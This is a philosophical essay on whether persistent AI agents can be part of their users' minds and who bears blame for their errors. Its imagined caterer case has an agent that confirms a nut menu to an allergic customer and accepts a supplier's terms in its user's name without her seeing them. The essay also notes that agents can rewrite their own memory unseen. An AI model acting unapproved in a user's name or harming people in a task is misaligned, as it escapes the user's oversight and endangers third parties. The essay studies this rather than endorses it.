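# When AI agents become part of a person's mind, and who answers for their errors

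## The extended mind and persistent AI agents

The extended mind thesis is the claim that things outside a person's body can be literal parts of that person's mind, not only aids to it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed it in 1998, with a paper notebook as their main example, and other philosophers have disputed it ever since.

Persistent AI agents have made the old argument about the extended mind a practical one. A persistent AI agent is a language model with lasting memory and tools that pursues tasks for one user over many sessions, partly on its own initiative. Like a notebook, it keeps information that its user relies on, but it also writes the entries and acts on them. When an agent's error harms someone, whose mistake it was may depend on whether the agent was part of its user's mind or a separate thing that the user employed.

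### Otto and his notebook

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. It seems clear that she believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she stopped to think. This was a standing belief, one a person holds even when not thinking about it. At any given time, most of a person's beliefs are standing beliefs.

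Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, writing down what he learns and looking things up when he needs them. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto, too, believed all along that the museum was on 53rd Street, and that his belief was in the notebook. *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* (Smart, 2021) retells the story and explains that the argument depends on roughly what job the stored information does for its owner, and the notebook does for Otto the job that memory does for Inga.

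One could object that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and learned the address when he looked. Clark and Chalmers thought this added an unnecessary step to the explanation. Nobody explains Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about her memory, and Otto uses his notebook as constantly as she uses her memory.

Clark and Chalmers also describe Twin Otto, who is exactly like Otto from the skin inwards but some time ago wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. So he walks to 51st Street. On their account, he believes the museum is there, so two men with identical brains have different beliefs, and Twin Otto's writing mistake has become a false belief of his own.

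The idea of the extended mind rests on the parity principle, which holds that if a process would count as cognitive in the head, it counts as cognitive wherever it happens. Clark and Chalmers introduced the principle with the computer game Tetris, in which players must fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in the imagination but about 300 milliseconds on the screen, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant did the same rotation at the same speed as the computer, few people would hesitate to call its work part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to treat the button differently just because it lies outside the skull.

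The principle does not let in everything a person ever consults. A tourist who looks at a guidebook once has not acquired a standing belief about every address in it. To mark the difference, Clark and Chalmers picked out four features of Otto's case, and these are the four criteria for a stored note to be a belief:

1. The notebook is constantly available. Where it holds relevant information, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
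2. The information in it is easy to reach.
3. Otto automatically endorses what he finds there, which is to say that he accepts it without checking, as one accepts one's own memory.
4. Otto consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers called the first three criteria crucial. They left open whether the fourth is necessary, because a person can perhaps acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever having endorsed it. This matters little for a paper notebook, since Otto writes the entries himself. They also treated the criteria as a matter of degree and allowed that some in-between cases have no definite answer. In 1998 they thought the Internet as a whole would probably fail several of the criteria, though certain files on a person's own computer might pass.

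The main rival to the extended mind thesis is the embedded view. *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert, 2004) defines it as the view that thinking depends very heavily on props in the environment, but that the props are not part of the thinking. In Wilson's (2013) words, thinking "takes place solely within the head". On the embedded view, Otto has a damaged memory and a very useful notebook, while on the extended mind thesis the notebook is part of his memory.

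Chalmers later tightened the claim in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*. He points out that even leading critics accept one kind of extension: if a silicon circuit outside the head took over the work of a damaged brain circuit, with a direct link to the rest of the brain, it could be part of the person's thinking. The disagreement is about extension through perception and action. Otto, for example, has to see his notebook and write in it. AI agents would be extensions of this disputed kind, since people use them by reading, typing and talking. Chalmers also reports that the philosopher Ned Block likes to say the thesis was false when Clark and Chalmers wrote it in 1995 but has since become true, thanks to smartphones and the like.

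Block's joke has a serious side, because the technology has changed so much since Otto's paper notebook. Much of the later debate concerned Google Search and Wikipedia, and Smart asks whether the criteria apply to every kind of technology or merely reflect the features of the notebook. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) takes the broad view that humans by nature build "hybrid thinking systems" out of biological and other resources. That may well be right, but an agent, unlike a notebook, can work while its user sleeps, and one has to look at the agent's parts to see how much the two differ.

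### How a persistent agent works

OpenAI's dots are a good example of persistent AI agents from late 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, dated 29 September, describes them as "always-on agents", and by 2 December they were available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. They compete with Meta's assistant, Muse, which Siegler (2026) noted in late October, in *Profoundly Proactive*, was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after its launch. Siegler also thinks that most people "still have absolutely no idea what to do with them".

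Any such agent is built on a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model behind dots is GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). A model on its own keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls language models "memory-less functions" and defines an agent as a model plus a "harness", which is ordinary computer code around the model. The harness assembles the prompt (the text that the model receives), processes the answer, calls outside tools, tracks the task's progress and then repeats the cycle, with no human guiding each step.

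An agent is persistent because of agent memory, which consists of notes about the user and past work that are stored outside the model and that the harness feeds back to it when needed. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, depended on strong cues from the user, such as a direct request to remember a fact, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. This is fairly close to Otto writing in his notebook. But the saved notes became outdated, and in April 2025 OpenAI introduced what it calls "dreaming", a background process that goes through past conversations and composes the memory from them without the user having to ask.

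A note affects an agent's work only once it is in the prompt. This step is easiest to see in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, because its working files are plain text. According to the Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the software automatically inserts certain instruction files into the prompt at each "wake-up", and one of those files directs the agent to open its memory file and daily logs first. The model then works with whatever those files contain. It has no separate memory of the events to check a note against, so it uses a wrong note as readily as a right one unless something sends the agent back to the original messages.

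Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins, according to OpenAI. With these tools, a model can send an email, change a booking or place an order as well as produce text. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements and debugging computer systems among the tasks dots can do.

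Some of this happens without a request. An OpenClaw agent has a "heartbeat", a prompt that the software sends it about every 30 minutes, and it can also have prompts scheduled for fixed times. OpenClaw's documentation has the agent check the user's mail and calendar, get in touch if an important email has arrived or an appointment is less than two hours away, and send nothing between 11 p.m. and 8 a.m. unless the matter is urgent. The documentation also says the agent may review and update its own memory file without asking, so it can rewrite the notes that will guide its later actions, possibly without the user knowing.

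Companies do make some agents stop for approval. ChatGPT Work, another OpenAI product, runs tasks on a schedule or in response to an event, but it waits for the user to approve "important actions", according to the news report *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you*. In one of OpenAI's examples for dots, a television drops $300 in price a few weeks after the user buys it. The dot notices the drop and checks the shop's price-match policy without approval, then starts a refund request once the user approves. Which steps need approval is a design decision, and the user sees only part of it.

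Finally, the company that runs a hosted service like dots can replace the model, rewrite the harness, change how the memory works or change which actions need approval. Otto's notebook has no company that can alter it in this way. Such changes are routine. For example, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 and changed in April 2025 and June 2026.

OpenAI's marketing uses language close to the philosophers'. A heading in *Introducing dots* reads "Dots are an extension of you". The Japanese version uses the word *bunshin*, which means something like a double or other self. The two descriptions do not quite agree, because an extension is part of the person and a double is someone else.

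### Two conditions for blame

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming a person for a harm. The control condition requires that the person could control what happened. On one standard reading, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, this means the person could have done otherwise. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what was at stake. According to *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the same encyclopedia, the usual view is that each condition is necessary and the two together are enough.

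A case from that entry shows why the "should have known" part matters. John, who works at a fitness centre, presses a button on the wall. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John took the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. But if there was a sign above the button, "Caution: activates treadmill", and he never read it, his ignorance may be his own fault. Most philosophers think that culpable ignorance does not fully excuse. Holly Smith calls the earlier lapse a "benighting act", something a person does or fails to do that leaves them ignorant later.

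Philosophers disagree about how much John has to foresee. Some say he must believe that Mary might break an arm, while others say he need only believe that someone might get hurt. The usual standard is "reasonable foreseeability", which covers what a person could reasonably have expected, whether or not they thought of it.

They also disagree about whether the knowledge must be in the person's thoughts at the time. If only conscious awareness counts, a babysitter who forgets that a child has a food allergy and serves the wrong food has at least a partial excuse. Many philosophers find that much too lenient. They think a standing belief is often enough, so the babysitter knew about the allergy in the way Inga knew the address, and failing to think of it is no defence.

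Otto's notebook therefore matters to the theory of blame. If a written note can be a standing belief, and a standing belief can satisfy the knowledge condition, then a person's notes help determine what that person knew.

### Dana's case

Dana is an imaginary caterer. For some months, a persistent agent has kept her firm's notes on customers, answered its mail and placed its orders. She relies on the agent's notes much as she used to rely on her own memory, and she seldom checks them.

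Two of Dana's customers have similar names, but only one is allergic to nuts. While tidying its memory, the agent merges their records into one, which contains the line "no nut allergy". Later the allergic customer books a dinner. The agent retrieves the merged record and confirms a menu with nuts. Dana's kitchen cooks the menu, and the customer eats the food and becomes seriously ill.

Twin Otto wrote down his own mistake, whereas Dana did not write the false line and had not read it before the dinner. She could have opened the file containing it at any time, and the customer's original message about the allergy was still in the firm's mailbox.

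The agent, answering the mail as usual, also accepted a supplier's new terms in Dana's name. The supplier now believes that Dana has agreed to terms she has never seen.

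## Does a persistent agent meet the four criteria?

Computer scientists often compare agent memory to Otto's notebook, but usually with the language model in Otto's place. Van Duijn and colleagues liken the text a model can take in at once to working memory, and the logs and facts that the harness stores to a notebook. *The Library Theorem* (2026) treats a model with an indexed file system as a different cognitive system from the model alone. On this view, the notes extend the model. Clark and Chalmers's criteria concern a person, so an agent could use its memory perfectly without extending its user's mind. To count as part of Dana's mind, the notes have to be available to her, easy for her to reach and accepted by her.

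### Availability

A resource must be easily available in most situations where the person needs it, but it does not have to be there every minute. Clark and Chalmers point out in *The Extended Mind* that Otto showers without his notebook and cannot read it in the dark. Nobody thinks Inga's belief about the museum disappears while she sleeps. So an hour's outage on a quiet Tuesday does not weaken Dana's case, but it would be a problem if the agent went down most Saturday evenings, when she has dinners to serve.

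*Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* (Heersmink, 2014) compares paper diaries with digital ones on this point. A digital diary needs a charged battery and can break down in more ways, but a copy in the cloud survives the loss of the phone. The same is true of an agent's notes.

If Dana stops paying for her subscription, or the company closes the service, she may lose the notes for good. Otto does not have this risk. Clark and Chalmers would probably not count it against the agent while the service is running. They say the danger of loss or damage does not disqualify a resource, since brains are also at risk.

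Model replacement is harder to judge. Suppose the company installs a new model and keeps Dana's notes word for word. The old model treated "no nut allergy" as enough to confirm a menu, while the new one asks the customer first. The notes are just as available, but they now lead to different actions, and Clark and Chalmers hold that information counts as a belief because of its role in guiding action. This weakens the agent's case somewhat, though a single replacement probably does not defeat it.

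Availability also depends on whether the store is routinely consulted. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook, and *Memory in the Loop* (2026) distinguishes this habit from how quickly a store can be read. For an agent, the harness can force a lookup at every step or leave the decision to the model. *The Library Theorem* warns that a model left to decide may ignore the index when it "already knows" an answer. Clark and Chalmers had the same worry about a Filofax, a paper organiser. If its owner often answers "I don't know" without opening it, its contents count less clearly as the owner's beliefs.

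Dana's agent did consult its notes before confirming the dinner. It passes on availability, as long as it does so routinely.

### Access

Inga has a friend, Lucy, whose memory has only a slow connection to the rest of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers say Lucy still believes the museum is on 53rd Street, as long as she can get at the information. They would hesitate to say so if she had to struggle for it with mixed results, or needed a psychotherapist to bring it out.

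An agent retrieves information quickly, but not always the right information. The model receives only what *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) calls a "curated slice of history", and the memory system can leave out the note that matters. In Dana's case, the search returned the merged record but not the customer's original message.

Human memory can also fail silently, as when Inga forgets an appointment without noticing. So a missed note does not show that the whole memory fails the criterion, but it does mean that we have to judge access note by note. Awkwardly, the false record here was easy to reach, while the true message was hard to reach in practice.

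Dana herself can open the file in seconds if she knows which one. If she asks the agent instead, she gets whatever its search returns. The agent therefore partly meets this criterion, and does better with short, well-organised notes than with a mailbox of several years.

### Automatic endorsement

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, describe a dilemma about this criterion. Otto does not fact-check his notebook, which is part of what makes it like a memory. Language models, however, make mistakes and have been bad at signalling them. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models mostly reported 80% to 100% confidence whether or not they were right. A careful user therefore checks the output, which fails the criterion. In their phrase, a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". A user who never checks meets the criterion but takes on the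 model's errors along with its knowledge, and experiments suggest that many people accept wrong answers this way.

How much this matters depends partly on how good the models are, and the 2024 figures describe systems that are now old. If agents became about as dependable as a good memory, a careful user could stop checking and the dilemma would go away.

The answer also depends on how strictly one reads "automatic". Oliveira (2025) reports in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability* that Clark later loosened the wording, so that the person endorses the information "more or less automatically" and does not usually scrutinise it. That leaves room for some checking. People go back to see whether they turned off the oven, and nobody concludes that the memory was outside their mind. A good caterer would ring a customer about a serious allergy even if she clearly remembered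 the answer, because the stakes are high, but she might trust her memory for the colour of the napkins.

Margondai and colleagues instead distinguish constitutive extension, as with the notebook, from adaptive extension, in which the user's trust is calibrated to how reliable the system is. Their model for adaptive extension is the AI extender, José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's term for an AI system that performs part of its user's own thinking. A careful user can have an AI extender. But Margondai and colleagues also say the important practical question is how the pairing affects people's abilities, not how to classify it. Someone who holds the embedded view could accept nearly all of this and still deny that the agent is part of anyone's mind.

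The dilemma leaves out a further difficulty. Otto reads the address and accepts it, whereas Dana never read the line about nuts. The model used the line without checking it, but that was a step in the software, and *Memory in the Loop* assigns endorsement to the loop that runs the model. Dana trusted the agent in general, which is a looser attitude than accepting a particular statement.

Even that general trust has an unusual basis. Heersmink says we commonly trust information without thinking about it because we wrote it ourselves or because many other people rely on it, as with a train timetable. Neither reason applies to Dana's customer notes. Heersmink describes an Australian television advertisement in which a parent shops from a list on a smartphone while a child at home adds things to it. The parent trusts the list only because they believe nobody else is writing it. Dana knows that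 the agent writes her notes, and she trusts it because it has worked so far.

So Dana meets this criterion for the notes she reads and accepts, but probably not for notes the agent acts on without her, unless general trust in a source counts as endorsing everything in it.

### Past endorsement

Otto's entries are in his notebook because he once consciously accepted them, but ChatGPT creates most of its memory entries without an explicit request from the user. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the donated histories of 80 users. They searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" or "forget", and found an explicit request in only 84 cases, or 4%.

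Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, ran a similar search on the histories of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They allowed for misspellings and for requests in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu as well as English, and again found no request for more than 95% of entries. Keyword searches miss indirect requests, so the true shares may be a little lower, but hardly enough to change the conclusion. Both studies cover the tool that saves individual notes during a chat. Where a background process writes the memory, users probably request even less of it.

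Users may still endorse what the notes contain. Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had said. Someone who writes "I'm vegetarian, what should I cook?" has consciously endorsed the fact, but not the decision to store it. Clark and Chalmers's wording covers both, since it requires the information to be there as a consequence of the endorsement. In other cases, the stored content differs from what the user said. Zaman and Hoque found that the memory turned passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits, which the user may never have accepted.

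Users can review and delete their entries, but being able to read a note doesn't mean they have endorsed it. The line in Dana's merged record fails the endorsement criterion under every interpretation, because nobody ever accepted it as true of the allergic customer.

The failure matters only if this criterion should be kept, which philosophers have long disputed. Clark and Chalmers already doubted that ordinary beliefs need to meet it, and it would be arbitrary to hold a notebook to a stricter standard than a brain. Rupert added a sharper objection in 2004. Conscious endorsement presumably happens inside the head, so if every belief requires it, the traditional, internal subject has a privileged place after all, which the extended mind thesis was supposed to deny.

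Dropping the past-endorsement criterion lets in far too much. If Otto constantly used and completely trusted a telephone directory service, he would seem, on the remaining three criteria, to believe every number in the directory before he asked for it. Piredda and Di Francesco (2020) trace the dispute in *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion*. They find Clark in 2008 stuck between keeping the criterion, which "looks too strong", and dropping it, which "opens the floodgates".

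Piredda and Di Francesco would replace past endorsement with transparent access. A carpenter at work attends to the nail, not the hammer, and they think an outside resource can be mental if the user similarly stops noticing it while remaining conscious of its results. Unlike past endorsement, transparent access depends on how the person uses the resource now, and it comes in degrees. They would count a very efficient electronic phone book as part of the user's mind if it also met the other three criteria, but not web pages found through Google, because nobody automatically endorses everything they find there.

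On this proposal, Dana's agent is a borderline case. It works so smoothly that she thinks about catering, not software, but she was never conscious of the merged record. Other philosophers reject transparency as a criterion, partly because people's own thinking is sometimes effortful and obtrusive.

In *Overextending the mind?*, Gertler (2007) accepts a version of the parity principle and agrees that Otto's notebook does the same job as Inga's memory, but concludes that neither holds mental states, because the mind consists only of what a person is thinking and experiencing at the time. This keeps external objects such as notebooks from counting as part of the mind, but it also implies that Inga has no belief about the museum until she thinks of it. If Gertler is right, none of the four criteria matters, and no agent's memory is ever part of a mind.

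In most cases, whether an agent qualifies depends on the disputed criterion of past endorsement, which there is good reason to keep in some form. Otto can reasonably accept what his notebook says without checking because he checked each entry when he wrote it. If Dana approved each note as the agent saved it, she too could rely on it later without checking again, and much of Margondai and colleagues' dilemma would disappear. Her notes could still go out of date, but so could Otto's. If she did not endorse the notes when they were saved, only the agent's track record would justify accepting them automatically later.

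### Heersmink's eight dimensions

If the criteria give a pass, a partial pass, a "depends" and a failure, one might doubt that a single yes or no is the right kind of answer. Heersmink thinks that tools are integrated with their users to different degrees, and proposes eight dimensions for describing how far:

- **Information flow** is the direction of the exchange. A road sign only informs its reader, while Otto writes in his notebook and later reads it. In the densest, "reciprocal" kind, each step depends on the one before, as when a writer redrafts an outline.
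- **Reliability** is how dependably the person can get at the information.
- **Durability** is how lasting the relationship is, from a single use to a permanent one.
- **Trust** is whether the person takes the information to be true.
- **Procedural transparency** is how little attention it takes to operate the tool.
- **Informational transparency** is how easily the person can understand what the tool presents.
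- **Individualization** is how closely the tool fits one user. At the far end, which the philosopher Kim Sterelny calls entrenchment, the user's habits have also adapted to the tool.
- **Transformation** is how much use changes the person's brain and skills, or the tool itself.

A system that scores high on every dimension is clearly extended, and one that scores low on every dimension is clearly embedded. For systems in between, there may be no definite answer. Heersmink does not offer the dimensions as necessary and sufficient conditions and declines to rank them, although the philosopher Robert Clowes has suggested that trust and transparency matter most for external memory.

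The scores in the following table are the author's own illustration, not Heersmink's. They assume a practised user like Otto or Dana.

| Dimension | Paper notebook | Chatbot without memory | Persistent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Medium: write now, read later | High within one chat, none between chats | High: reciprocal over months |
| Reliability | High | Medium: needs a working service | Medium: also depends on retrieval |
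| Durability | High | Low to medium: frequent use, but each chat starts afresh | High, unless the company changes or ends the service |
| Trust | High: the user wrote it | Low to medium | Varies by user; high for Dana |
| Procedural transparency | High | Medium to high | High: often needs no action at all |
| Informational transparency | High | High: plain language | High: plain language |
| Individualization | High | Low | High |
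| Transformation | Medium: changes the user's habits, but the page stays as written | Low to medium | High for the agent, uncertain for the user |

The persistent agent scores much closer to the notebook than to the chatbot, mostly because of its memory. But a high score does not guarantee that the agent's notes are reliable. The note "No nut allergy" scores well on informational transparency because it is easy to understand. That criterion does not cover where a note came from or whether it is true.

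Individualization is also misleading here. Heersmink observes that people trust individualized tools almost automatically because they designed the contents themselves. An agent individualizes itself, so Dana's fits her closely even though she hasn't done the work that would normally justify her trust.

*Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, a short research proposal with no results yet, would add an experimental test to Heersmink's eight dimensions. Researchers would alter the AI system's memory and see whether the person's reasoning changes, then alter the person's goals and see whether the system's output and internal workings change. Effects in both directions would show that the person and the system are coupled. Almost any chatbot would probably pass this test, which may be why the proposal also requires high scores on several of the dimensions.

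### Oliveira's maintainability

Heersmink's scores can change over time, and Oliveira is concerned with who keeps track of them. Otto judged his notebook once and it stayed much the same. An AI system that was trustworthy when its user adopted it can change later, and it may also come to influence the user's preferences. Oliveira therefore proposes a further criterion, maintainability, which requires the person to keep checking that the outside component is reliable, trustworthy and accessible. If it fails on any of these, the person must expel it from the system, which ends the extended mind. This requires the AI system to have an off-switch from the start and to remain subordinate to the person.

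Oliveira argues that the original criteria make little sense without continual evaluation, because nobody would want them to hold only on the day of adoption. That seems right as practical advice but more doubtful as a criterion for being part of a mind. People do not continually evaluate their own memories and cannot expel them, so Oliveira demands something of an agent that no brain provides. Constant evaluation also conflicts with automatic endorsement unless the two apply at different levels, for example if Dana audits a sample of records every month and relies on individual notes in between.

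Before the dinner, Dana did not meet the maintainability criterion because she seldom checked anything. Her off-switch would not fully solve the problem. It lets her leave the service, but if the company replaces the model overnight, she can evaluate the new one only after it has started answering her mail.

### Zhao's three tests

In *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, Zhao (2026) uses three tests instead of the four criteria to decide when an AI system stops being a model of a person's thinking and becomes a component of it. The system must pass all three.

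Bidirectional adaptation requires the system to learn how this particular user makes decisions, beyond how people generally do. The user must also adapt, enough that losing the system hurts more than switching to an equivalent one would. The two adaptations must depend on each other over a sustained period, and Zhao proposes at least six months. Formally, the condition is I(H; A) > τ, where I(H; A) is the mutual information between the human's state and the AI's (how much can be inferred about one from the other) and τ is a threshold.

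Functional equivalence requires three things. First, judges who do not know the source cannot tell the system's output from the person's. Second, the system handles new situations about as consistently as the person does. Third, the structure of its internal representations matches the person's, so that, for instance, it treats options as similar when the person finds them similar. The system must reach φ(AI) ≥ (1 − δ) × φ(human), where φ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well someone or something performs a mental function and δ is a tolerance that varies by field.

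Causal coupling requires that a change to the system changes what the person goes on to think and do. Formally, P(H′ | do(A := a)) ≠ P(H′), where H′ is the person's next state and do(A := a) means that an experimenter has set the system's state A to a. The effect must also be specific to the person, so Zhao does not count the influence of a search engine, which is roughly the same for everybody.

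Zhao draws five predictions from this theory:

1. AI systems will predict a user's decisions nearly as well as the user can. If people predict their own next-day scheduling with 75% accuracy, and δ is 8%, the system must reach 69%.
2. Readers will be unable to tell a system's messages from its user's.
3. Long-term users will show measurable changes in thinking that reflect their AI system.
4. Changes in the system and changes in the user will go together.
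5. Systems will recognise stress, fatigue and mood about as well as a human observer. Zhao calls this the most speculative of the five.

Evidence against the theory would include prediction that stopped improving for more than two years despite at least ten times the data, or users who did not adapt at all. Zhao also distinguishes integration from loss of skill. When a function has been integrated, the person and system together do at least as well as the person once did alone, whereas loss of skill makes both the person and the pair do worse on new problems. Neither of the two main studies Zhao cites for bidirectional adaptation measured all of its conditions at once.

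Even if all five predictions came true, a critic could reply that the agent is only a very good imitation that strongly influences its user. A ghostwriter who had worked with someone for ten years might produce the same results. Zhao answers by relying on functionalism, the view that a mental function is whatever does a certain job, and by assuming that everything essential to the function shows in behaviour. Zhao concedes that readers who reject functionalism will reject the theory. The experiments would therefore show how tightly people and agents are coupled, but it would still take a philosophical argument to conclude that the agent is part of the person's mind.

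Zhao also ranks systems on a scale from 0 to 4. Notebooks are at level 0, which is mere tool use, and personal AI assistants are at level 2, where a system supposedly becomes a component of the user's thinking. This fits poorly with the four criteria, because they require functional equivalence, which systems reach only at level 3. Dana's agent has changed how she works, and its errors reach her kitchen. But nobody has tested whether it handles customers as she would, and the "some months" she has used it may be less than six. At level 2 the agent would already be a component of her thinking, even though it hasn't been shown to meet the criteria.

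### Which verdicts depend on which account

The verdict on availability is the most stable, because Clark and Chalmers, Heersmink and Oliveira all want dependable access and Dana mostly has it. The sharpest disagreement is over who writes the notes. If Dana turned off automatic note-taking and dictated every entry herself, her agent would meet the past endorsement criterion and almost match Clark and Chalmers's original case. But it would drop towards the level of a notebook on Zhao's scale, because it would no longer adapt to her.

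If Dana ran regular audits, she would satisfy Oliveira, and Margondai and colleagues would approve, but the audits would count against her on a strict reading of automatic endorsement. Gertler would reach the same verdict whatever Dana did.

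## Can something that acts on its own be part of a person's mind?

None of the four criteria covers who starts a process, since Otto's notebook does nothing until he opens it. Dana's agent goes through her mail and answers some of it without waiting for her, and she may find out later or not at all. Someone could accept all four criteria and still think such an agent is more like an employee than a memory.

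"Autonomous" can mean that a system does tasks without anyone directing each step, which persistent agents certainly do. It can also mean that a system has purposes of its own, and whether these agents do is much more disputed. Most of what follows concerns the first meaning.

### An extended person or a team

Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) introduced a notation for the distinction in *AI Extenders*, where A is the person and E is the outside element. A[E] is a single individual, A, who thinks with E as part of their own equipment. A+E is a team whose abilities belong to the two of them together.

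Their example is translation. Someone who has a program translate a whole novel has outsourced the job. If they study the output and pick up some elegant solutions, they have learned something they can now use without the program. But a person who works with the program constantly, leaves it the easy passages and knows where it fails is A[E], and may translate better than the person or the program could alone.

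Hernández-Orallo and Vold define an extender as an element coupled to a person that enables or improves their thinking, and whose benefit disappears when it is taken away. The person may even end up worse off than before they had it, because their own skill has declined. Dana's agent easily passes this test. Without it she would not know her customers' allergies, and she is probably out of practice at remembering them. But a manager whose trusted deputy resigns is in the same position, so the test does not distinguish an extender from a colleague. That distinction has to depend on autonomy, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold call the extender's lack of it "crucial" for the case to count as extension rather than collaboration.

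Hernández-Orallo and Vold argue that if an AI system E counts as an extension of a person A, written A[E], whatever A[E] creates should belong to A, whereas a team would share it. They also point out that a message written with an AI system looks less deceptive if the sender is A[E], because the recipient has then heard from A and not from a machine acting on A's behalf.

But they don't apply the assumption consistently. Their list of abilities that AI might extend includes planning a person's day, replying to emails and telling someone they are fired. These are the kinds of task a persistent agent can do unsupervised. They also allow that a parent can extend a child's mind, even though parents are fully autonomous.

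Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026), in *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, reject the assumption outright. On their account, whether a system extends its user's mind depends on how well it is integrated with the user along several dimensions. If so, autonomy alone does not disqualify a system. None of Heersmink's eight dimensions measures autonomy, and autonomy may raise a system's score on some of them. For example, an agent that reads Dana's mail without being asked learns more about her and takes up less of her attention.

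They also deny that an extension has to improve its user's thinking. This seems right, because Twin Otto's notebook gave him a false belief and nobody concluded from this that the notebook was no longer part of his mind.

Cassinadri and Bianchini describe the variety using three relations between person and system from an earlier classification by Fasoli: constitutive, complementary and substitutive. In the plain sense of the words, a constitutive tool makes a piece of thinking possible, a complementary one shares the work with the user's own abilities, and a substitutive one does the work in the user's place. Dana's agent could stand in all three relations to her in one morning. It finds a pattern in hundreds of orders that she could never have found by hand, then drafts a menu that she corrects, then answers a customer alone. Only the last looks like a problem for the extended mind thesis.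 Whether the agent extends Dana's mind could therefore differ from task to task, and it may be a mistake to ask the question about the agent as a whole.

This allows for autonomous extenders but doesn't show that any particular agent is one. Longtime business partners are also closely integrated, and most people would call them a team rather than a single mind. To say more, we need to know exactly what the objection is to counting a process the person did not start as part of their mind.

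### The agency problem

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, encountered this question while building "Digital Andy", a chatbot that answers questions about Andy Clark's philosophy. They split 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, into passages and stored them in a searchable database. When a user types a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning, adds them to the prompt and sends it to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. When they asked the model "Who is Otto?" without the database, it described the Germanic origins of the name. With the database, it correctly described the man with the notebook.

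Smart and colleagues considered two reasons to doubt that the database is part of Digital Andy's mind as the notebook is part of Otto's. One was that the model had evidently learned about Clark in training, because it did fairly well without the database once they told it to impersonate him. They did not find this serious. If Inga knew the museum's address but relied on a notebook anyway, the notebook would still be guiding her.

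They call the other reason the agency problem. Otto opens his own notebook, but the app does Digital Andy's searching, and the model only receives the result. The process begins and ends with the app, so one could equally call the model part of the app's extended processing. They conclude that Digital Andy probably does not qualify as an extended system. In a footnote, they add that the three of them disagreed about how much the problem matters, and that the paper gives the lead author's view.

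Smart and colleagues were asking about the model's mind, not a user's. They remove the agency problem for the model with "active" retrieval, in which the model triggers its own lookups, as Otto does. But the more Dana's agent looks up for itself, the stronger the case that its notes extend the agent's mind rather than Dana's.

The problem is harder to avoid in Dana's case. Smart and colleagues observe that in the standard examples, a person triggers the process and the process then affects that same person. Otto opens the notebook and then walks to 53rd Street. Dana's use of her agent fits this pattern when she asks it which customers cannot eat nuts. The dinner confirmation did not fit, because an incoming email triggered it and the answer went to the customer.

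In one variant in the paper, a helper called George looks things up for Otto. Smart and colleagues put this case to the chatbot Digital Andy, which answered that Otto's mind could still be extended. That is weak evidence because the chatbot draws on Clark's own writings, but they partly agree with it. They think Otto's mind might still be extended if George responds to Otto's requests, or if he watches Otto and anticipates his needs. George would then be part of the network behind Otto's beliefs, and saying that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street would still help predict his behaviour.

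A George who anticipates Otto's needs is the most relevant to AI agents, because he acts without being asked. Suppose he sees Otto putting on his coat and says "53rd Street". An agent does the same when it reminds its user of an appointment in two hours. Inga's memories often come to her unasked too. She walks past a bakery and remembers that she promised to bring a cake, and nobody denies that the memory is hers because she didn't go looking for it. By the parity principle, then, a process can't be excluded from the mind just because it starts unprompted.

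Suppose George, without telling Otto, rings the museum and signs him up for a three-year membership. The paper doesn't include this case, but it resembles what Dana's agent did when it confirmed the menu. Otto did nothing here, so there is no action of his for his beliefs to explain. Who starts the process seems to matter less than whether its result comes back to the person, who can then act on it or ignore it. Dana sees the agent's reminders, drafts and answers, but she may never see an email it sends in her name.

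This cannot be a strict rule either, because a practised driver who brakes before noticing a cyclist has still done the braking. But the driver pressed the pedal with their own foot, so the example leaves open whether a device's movements could ever count as its user's behaviour.

### Gertler's robot

In *The Narrow Mind*, a draft that reaches the same conclusion as the 2007 chapter, Gertler asks what happens if Otto programs a robot with the information in his notebook. The robot goes with him to the museum and reminds him of his destination when necessary. If the notebook held some of Otto's beliefs, the robot now holds them too. If standing beliefs can also cause behaviour directly, without the person thinking of them, then whatever the robot does because of that information would seem to be Otto's behaviour, even if Otto is asleep in a chair.

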